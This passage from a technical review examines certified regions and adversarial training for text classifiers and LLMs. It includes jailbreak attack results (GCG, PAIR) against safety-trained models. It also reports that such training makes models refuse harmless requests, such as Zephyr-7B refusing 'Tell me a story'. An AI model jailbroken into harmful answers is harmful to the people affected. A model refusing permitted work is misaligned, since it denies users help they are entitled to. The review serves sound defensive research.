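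The table gives the percentage of regions that Marabou verified. Data augmentation adds word-level variants to the robot-question training data and Polyjuice paraphrases to the medical-query training data. Adversarial training uses the type of region named in the row.

| Region | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.79 | 0.24 | 18.46 |
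| Robot, word-level boxes | 11.69 | 11.30 | 45.12 |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 37.96 | 5.77 | 62.57 |
| Medical, paraphrase boxes | 61.57 | 38.22 | 82.24 |

Adversarial training on the boxes lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset. It did not change generalisability, because the regions stayed the same.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the boxes' meaning-based shape was the key to this improvement, but the evidence is mixed. A classifier trained on cubes passed verification on 41.93% of the word-level robot boxes, close to the 45.12% for one trained on the boxes themselves. On the medical paraphrase boxes, Marabou verified 66.22% for the classifier trained on cubes and 82.24% for the one trained on boxes. With ERAN, the classifier trained on cubes did slightly better, at 59.76% against 57.36%. Training on some region of suitable size clearly helps, but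 the benefit of the exact shape depends on the dataset and the verifier.

### Wrong-class sentences inside verified regions

A verified box can contain a sentence that should have a different label, in which case the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. Casadio and colleagues measure this with what they call embedding error, the percentage of boxes that contain at least one sentence from the other class. In their experiment, they used up to 16 variants of each sentence, including paraphrases from the chatbot Vicuna, and counted only sentences in verified boxes.

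None of the 12,709 variants of non-medical sentences fell inside a verified medical box. The highest embedding error for robot questions was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes, but the 3,400 include boxes that failed verification. About 744 boxes (21.89%) passed, so the rate among verified boxes was about 0.4%.

The verified robot boxes contained 9,530 variants of robot questions and 101 variants of other sentences, such as "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". About 1% of the generated sentences inside the boxes therefore came from the wrong class. Inconsistent labels may explain some of these errors. The dataset labels the scrambled sentence "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but the researchers count robot questions with reordered words as positive variants.

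This measurement misses paraphrases that change the meaning of a robot question, because every variant inherits the label of its original. For example, Vicuna rewrote "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". The new question does not ask whether the chatbot is human, but it still counts as a robot question. Two annotators checked 50 Vicuna paraphrases from the robot dataset. One judged 20% of the labels wrong and the other 24%, but they often disagreed about which ones, so these rates are rough.

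If such a paraphrase helps define a box, the box contains it, and adversarial training teaches the classifier to accept it. This may be one reason the robot filter became less selective. After training on the unfiltered boxes, it caught 98.63% of the robot questions in the test set, up from 91.29%, but the share of flagged sentences that were robot questions fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With the largest encoder, which has 2.7 billion parameters, that share fell to 60.18%.

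The researchers tried to remove poor variants by discarding those whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. This increased the share of verified robot boxes from 15.92% to 21.89%. But the filter uses the same encoder whose errors it is meant to catch, so it cannot detect a change in meaning that the encoder misses.

### Testing regions with the sentences that built them

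Generalisability is meant to estimate how many new sentences a region will contain. This works only if the test sentences are independent of those that define the region. In the first experiments, the two sets come from related generators. All six kinds of word change used to build the robot boxes also appear among the test variants, and Polyjuice generated paraphrases for both the medical boxes and their test set. Some generation rules have few possible results, so the same sentence can occur in both sets.

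In the later experiment with Vicuna, the variants used to build the boxes and those used to test them appear to be the same set. The paper uses the same symbol for both, and the results fit this reading. With ordinary training, 58.71% of the medical boxes passed verification and 58.82% of the variants lay in verified boxes. After adversarial training on the unfiltered boxes, the figures were 70.61% and 70.05%. The two percentages would nearly match if each verified box contained all the variants used to build it. New variants should fall outside more often, because a vector is outside the box if any of its 30 coordinates is out of range.

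The paper reports that 70.6% of the variants fell inside verified boxes for its best medical filter. This is weak evidence that the boxes cover what users will write. A stricter test would build the boxes from generated variants and then count how many questions written by other people fall inside the verified boxes.

Negation does not always preserve a text's label. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity, so it may reasonably keep its label. In sentiment analysis, negation would often reverse the label. Casadio and colleagues say they left negation out for medical queries because "no pain when straightening knee" may not deserve the same label as "pain when straightening knee". But a footnote lists negation among the changes in the medical test set, so it is unclear whether the 28.74% includes negated queries.

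In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) later tested regions on held-out prompts, using toxic-prompt classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the last hidden vectors of 9,900 harmful prompts and tested them on 100 other harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. A single box contained 83% of the held-out harmful prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Splitting the prompts into clusters and drawing a box around each raised Llama's figure to at most 28%.

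Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to the way it spreads harmful prompts over a large region, but the number of coordinates in its vectors may explain much of the drop. A new prompt falls outside the box if it sets a new minimum or maximum in any coordinate. If the held-out prompts come from the same distribution as the 9,900 that define the box, the chance of this is about 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, while those of the smallest GPT-2 have 768. If the coordinates also varied independently, about 86% of new prompts would fall inside the GPT-2 box and 44% inside the Llama box, even without any difference in how the models represent harm.

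For the final verification, the researchers built the boxes from all 10,000 harmful prompts. Each classifier's last step computes a linear score and flags the prompt if the score is high enough, so interval bounds give the exact lowest score in each box.

Every box configuration contained a vector that the classifier does not flag. Kezins and colleagues call these results safety holes, but they cannot convert the vectors back into prompts. With a linear score, a classifier that flags every prompt used to build the convex hull also flags every vector in the hull. So when a box fails, either the classifier misses one of those prompts or the only unflagged vectors lie outside the hull. Scoring the 10,000 prompts would distinguish the two cases. If the classifier flags them all, the failed box does not show that any harmful text goes unflagged.

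The same paper fits normal distributions to the vectors of harmful prompts and calculates how likely the classifier is to flag a vector drawn from them. With a threshold that balances missed prompts against false alarms, this probability was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions and do not bound the success of an attack, because an attacker can search for unusual prompts.

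### The unverified sentence encoder

Neither study verifies the transformer that produces the vectors. A certificate for a set of texts requires two facts:

1. The encoder maps every text in the set to a vector inside the region.
2. The classifier gives every vector in the region the same label.

Casadio and colleagues prove that the classifier assigns the same label to every point in each verified box. The certificate covers an altered text only if its vector also lies in the box, and changing one word could move the vector outside it.

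If the set of texts is small, the operator can encode every text and check whether all the vectors fall inside the certified region. The region is unnecessary in that case, because running the small classifier on each vector gives the exact answer. If the set is too large to encode every text, a verifier has to bound the encoder's output over the whole set.

Such a proof is difficult for current encoders. Casadio and colleagues estimate that the best general verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while the basic version of BERT has about 110 million. Their smallest encoder, with 22 million, is small enough by this estimate, but the transformer verifiers described earlier often certify only small changes to word embeddings, and their bounds tend to loosen with depth.

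The second fact was also harder to prove with larger encoders in these experiments. After adversarial training, Marabou verified 73.47% of the medical boxes with the smallest encoder but only 24.92% with the largest. The boxes from the larger encoders had much greater volumes, so this difference does not necessarily mean that the classifiers handled real queries worse.

The researchers suggest that a deployed filter use the verified boxes together with the classifier. This cannot catch more questions than the classifier alone, because the classifier already labels every vector in a verified box positive.

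A region proof is more useful when the filter receives vectors directly, as in the earlier example of a phone app that computes the embeddings. The proof guarantees the label for every vector in the verified boxes, but an attacker who controls the app can also send a vector outside them. To block this attack, the server would have to reject every vector outside the boxes, including those of legitimate questions.

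## Training on one threat model to resist the other

Many researchers train text classifiers on perturbed embeddings to protect them against word substitutions, because adversarial vectors take much less computation to find than adversarial texts. Whether this training works against substitutions depends largely on where the training vectors lie in the embedding space.

### One training step in each form

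Adversarial training alternates between searching for an altered input on which the model has a large error and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The threat model determines the set of altered inputs to search.

If the altered inputs are texts, the search has to run the model on each candidate. For a review with 200 changeable words and five substitutes for each, trying every one-word change takes 1,000 runs. Trying every combination of changes is infeasible. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) puts the average number of combinations for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸.

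With embeddings, one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, which shows how the error changes as each coordinate of the 200 vectors moves. The search shifts all the vectors slightly in the direction that increases the error, moves any that have left the allowed region back into it, and repeats, so ten rounds take only 20 passes.

In the invented example, the score for "good" is 1.5 − x + y, so the weights are −1 and 1 and the constant is 1.5. Suppose each update adds 0.1 times the vector found by the search to the weights, and 0.1 to the constant. The table compares one update on the worst listed substitute with one on the worst vector in a ball of radius 1:

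| Search | Vector found | Score there | New score of "great" | New score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution set | (2, 1), "great" | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Ball, p = 2 | (0.71, −0.71), no word | 0.09 | 0.67 | −0.26 |

The lowest score in the ball is below the lowest score in the word list, but the update based on the ball raises the score of "great" much less than the update based on the word list. It raises that score by 0.17, and it raises the score of "bad", which should stay negative, by 0.24.

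HotFlip uses the gradient to choose real substitute words, so it needs few passes and still trains on words. Its estimate of a substitution's effect on the score is exact if the score is linear, but can be wrong for a network.

### Two kinds of mismatch

Training a classifier to resist perturbations within an embedding ball can fail to protect it against word substitutions, because some substitutes lie outside the ball. Suppose "good" is at x = 0, "great" is at x = 2, and the classifier is correct when its score, 1.5 − x, is positive. The lowest score in the ball of radius 1 around "good" is 0.5, so a search of the ball finds no error. But the score of "great" is −0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong.

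The region can also contain vectors that no attacker can submit. The classifier in the earlier example has a score of 0.5 at all three words but −0.5 at their average, (1, 1). Training on the hull changes the weights to correct that point, although the classifier already classifies every allowed word correctly. This uses capacity that the network could use elsewhere and may lower its accuracy on ordinary text. If the region also contains a word such as "bad", training teaches the classifier the wrong label for that word.

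### Searching inside the hull

Dong and colleagues chose the convex hull of each word's substitutes as the training region because it fits the substitutes more closely than a box or a ball. When they projected the word vectors into two dimensions, the hull's area was on average 29.2% of that of the smallest box around the same words and 8.4% of that of the smallest ball.

Their method writes a point in the hull as a weighted average of the substitutes' embeddings:

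u = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ, where wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The formula turns any values of zⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1, so the gradient search can change these values freely without leaving the hull.

For "good", "great" and "fine", setting every z to 0 gives equal weights and the point (1, 1), where the linear score is 1.5. The gradient of the score with respect to z is (0, −1/3, 1/3). A gradient descent step with step size 3 changes z to (0, 1, −1) and the weights to about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The score falls to 0.92, and further steps move the point closer to "great", where the score is 0.5.

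With other scores, the search may settle between words. Dong and colleagues discourage this by subtracting a penalty, α times the average entropy of the weights over all positions, from the error that the search tries to maximize. The entropy at one position is

H(w) = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₖ ln wₖ)

The entropy of the weights is 0 when one word has all the weight and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three words share it equally. The paper sets α = 10, so the penalty for the average of the three words is 11. In the example with a negative score at (1, 1), moving there from a word increases the log loss by only 0.5, so the search now does better at a word.

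The weight update then reduces both the ordinary error and the difference between the model's predictions for the original text and for the altered vectors. It also adjusts the embeddings of all the substitutes at once, because each contributes to the average.

The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered text, under the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and under PWWS, another word-substitution attack.

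| Training | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, convolutional | SNLI, summed word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 / 1.0 / 0.2 | 87.2 / 7.0 / 11.3 | 80.1 / 28.8 / 15.4 |
| Ball | 84.6 / 20.1 / 11.7 | 84.5 / 36.7 / 46.2 | 74.8 / 35.0 / 16.7 |
| Box, with interval bounds | 76.8 / 64.7 / 59.6 | 81.0 / 75.0 / 69.5 | 79.4 / 75.0 / 72.1 |
| Real words chosen by gradient | 83.2 / 72.5 / 66.7 | 80.3 / 51.2 / 74.1 | 78.2 / 65.6 / 57.2 |
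| Hull | 82.5 / 79.0 / 77.1 | 81.7 / 78.2 / 76.2 | 77.2 / 76.3 / 75.1 |

Training on embedding balls helped little against word substitutions. On SNLI it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 5.3 points and raised accuracy under the PWWS attack by only 1.3 points. The small size of the balls may explain much of this. The researchers normalized the embeddings and tried radii from 0.1 to 1. If they followed Miyato and colleagues and gave every coordinate a variance of 1, two unrelated 300-dimensional vectors would be about √600 ≈ 24 apart, and most substitutes would probably lie outside even the largest ball.

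On IMDB, removing the entropy penalty lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 78.2% to 75.1% under the genetic attack and from 75.7% to 61.6% under PWWS. Accuracy on unaltered text also fell by 1.6 points. This supports the idea that training on vectors far from any word wastes effort. On SNLI, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by at most three points.

Much of the protection came from the word vectors. An LSTM with ordinary training scored 73.4% under the genetic attack when it used the vectors from hull training, and 7.9% when it used GloVe vectors. Training took about two GPU hours for the IMDB networks and 12 to 15 for SNLI. BERT lost much more accuracy on unaltered reviews, falling from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

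### Sampling inside the hull

An earlier method, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), also trains on hulls but starts from random points in them. It draws each point's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. A parameter controls how evenly the distribution spreads the weight, and small values put nearly all of it on one word, so most sampled vectors lie close to real words. A gradient search then moves the sampled points to places where the error is larger.

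The deployed system also samples, drawing 16 points from the hulls of the submitted words and combining the resulting predictions. This creates another mismatch. If an attacker replaces "good" with "great", the system samples around "great", whose synonyms might include "huge", which is not a synonym of "good". Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that also contains the synonyms of each synonym, with less weight on those more distant words.

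This larger region mattered more than any other part of the method. On IMDB, the full method reached 75.4% accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack. Accuracy dropped by 45.0 points when training used only the smaller hulls, by 34.6 without the gradient search and by 9.4 without the combined predictions. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than two points in each case.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their hull method with randomly replacing words with real synonyms, in both training and use. Under the unfiltered attack, an LSTM scored 8.1% with random synonyms and 77.2% with the hull method. Vectors that match no word can evidently be useful for training, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because the hull method also searched for harmful points and covered more distant synonyms.

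Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, and hull training has become a baseline for newer work. In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues returned to noise around each word. Their method, Text-RS, scales Gaussian noise to the distance between a word and its synonyms, and training can reduce the noise where it does too much harm. For a convolutional network on IMDB, Text-RS scored 82.3% under the genetic attack, against 79.0% for the hull training of Dong and colleagues. The paper proves a radius for a voting classifier, but these figures measure accuracy under attack.

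The same comparison included three attacks on BERT that use a language model to suggest changes, so they are not limited to a fixed synonym list. Against these attacks, hull training scored 33.9% to 35.2% and Text-RS scored 37.8% to 40.5%, while ordinary BERT scored at most 13.1%. Training on regions around synonyms therefore gave some protection against other changes, but far less than against listed synonyms.

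### Continuous training of language models

Recent work applies training on continuous embedding perturbations to language models that should refuse harmful requests. Researchers measure attack success, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The attacks often rephrase the whole request or append text to it, which usually changes the number of tokens and so puts the request outside any ball around the original embeddings. Any transfer to these attacks therefore has to come from the model learning something more general than resistance to perturbations inside the ball.

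Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). In each training step, they shift the embeddings of a harmful request within a small ball to make a harmful answer more likely, then train the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely for the shifted request. Their main method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

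The table compares its cost with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attack texts:

| | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward / backward passes per altered request | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 |
| Requests and conversations per weight update | 256 | 64 |
| Time per weight update | 1,567.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

After allowing for the different batch sizes, CAT is still about 120 times as fast per example.

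Xhonneux and colleagues report that all five models became more resistant to discrete attacks, and that no attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with a variant called CAPO. The same fine-tuning without the shifted embeddings brought no improvement, so the protection depended on them. PAIR, an attack that rephrases requests, still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B.

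They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's error under continuous attack and its error under GCG, an attack that appends text. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with continuous attacks. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a continuous test can replace a discrete one for other models.

After this training, a model can keep its scores on standard benchmarks and still refuse harmless requests in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run knowledge tests such as MMLU without the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. For example, Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please".

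### Combining both kinds of training

*MixAT* (2025) compares continuous training, training on rephrased requests, and two combinations of them, DualAT and MixAT. DualAT trains on either the original request with shifted embeddings or a rephrased request with unshifted embeddings. MixAT also shifts the embeddings of rephrased requests, so its training region consists of balls around several texts. The table gives percentages for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one attack succeeded, and the next column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

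| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | – |
| Continuous (CAT) | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | $20 |
| Rephrased requests | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | $9 |
| DualAT | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 | – |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG texts | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 | $80 |

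The model trained on continuous embedding perturbations resisted most appended texts but often failed on rephrased requests, and the model trained on rephrased requests had the opposite weakness. MixAT took less total training time than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer.

Larger models showed a similar pattern. Each cell gives the success rate of any attack, then the share of harmless requests answered.

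| Model | None | Continuous | Rephrased requests | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 70.0 / 84.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 85.0 / 71.6 | 15.0 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | 100.0 / 92.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 |

MixAT greatly reduced the success of these attacks, but all three models then refused more than half of the harmless requests. This is a hard test because the requests are designed to look harmful. MMLU scores fell by about two points or less, so they barely reflect the excessive refusals.

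The training texts also have to be updated as the model changes. Generating all attacks in advance on the original model raised the success rate of any attack on Llama3-8B from 25.0% to 52.5%.

Small samples and random variation limit what these figures can establish. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2's Zephyr-7B and 10% against their own CAT model. *MixAT* tested the published models and found 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Two more runs of PAIR against the same CAT model gave 17.5% and 5.0%.

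Even a measured success rate of zero can mislead when the test set is small. Plain harmful requests and four rephrasing attacks, including PAIR, all failed against the MixAT version of Zephyr-7B on the 40 requests. On a larger set of 240, at least one of the five methods succeeded for 6.7% of requests. The two results are consistent, because zero successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence.

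### A theory of transfer from 2026

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) give what they describe as the first theoretical explanation of this transfer. They study a linear transformer that receives N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. The attacker later shifts the inputs of M examples by up to ρ, before the model embeds them.

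The expected error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training radius makes the fraction smaller if these values stay the same. With two singular values of 1, the second factor is 2 at ε = 0, 1 at ε = 1 and about 0.12 at ε = 2.

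The containment rule gives an intuition for this result. If the matrix stretches no input by more than a factor of σ_max, an input shift of length ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max · ρ. A training ball with at least this radius contains the embedding of every such shifted input.

The theorem leaves the main difficulty with words unsolved because its attacker makes continuous changes. Fu and Wang draw a parallel with tokens written as one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so a ball around a token contains either no other token or the whole vocabulary, and cannot separate synonyms from other words. The bound also includes a constant that larger training radii do not reduce, and the singular values may change with the training radius.

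Fu and Wang used the formula to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT. They tested both methods on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentages before adversarial training, after CAT and after ER-CAT. The win rate is how often a judge model rates the tested model's answer above an older reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Model | Success of GCG | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
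|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT protected every model against GCG and took less than 17 minutes per model, but the win rate fell by 14 to 75 points. ER-CAT recovered some of this loss on Vicuna and Mistral but increased it on the other four models. The recovery may not come from the new penalty, because ER-CAT also reduced the weight of the adversarial error from 0.5 to 0.1. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect.

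### From attack results to a guarantee

Higher accuracy under attack does not certify robustness, because a stronger attack or a longer list of substitutes can lower that accuracy. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the LSTM trained with random synonyms had 40.5% accuracy under attack when a language model filtered the attacker's substitutes and 8.1% without the filter.

A certificate does not protect against a longer list either, but the list it covers is explicit. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews for their convolutional network. Dong and colleagues measured only 69.5% accuracy under the PWWS attack for a network trained in the same way. The two results need not conflict, because PWWS ran without the language-model filter and could use substitutes outside the certified lists.

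To certify an adversarially trained classifier, researchers have to fix its weights and then apply a proof method. How well the classifier resists attacks does not predict whether the proof will succeed. The networks that Jia and colleagues trained with random substitutions are an example. When bounds fail, enumeration or voting over random variants may still produce a certificate.

Nobody can begin to prove that a language model is robust to rephrased requests until someone defines the set of rephrasings, and "all rephrasings of this request" is not a clear definition. The set of texts that can be appended to a request is clearly defined but far too large to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens.
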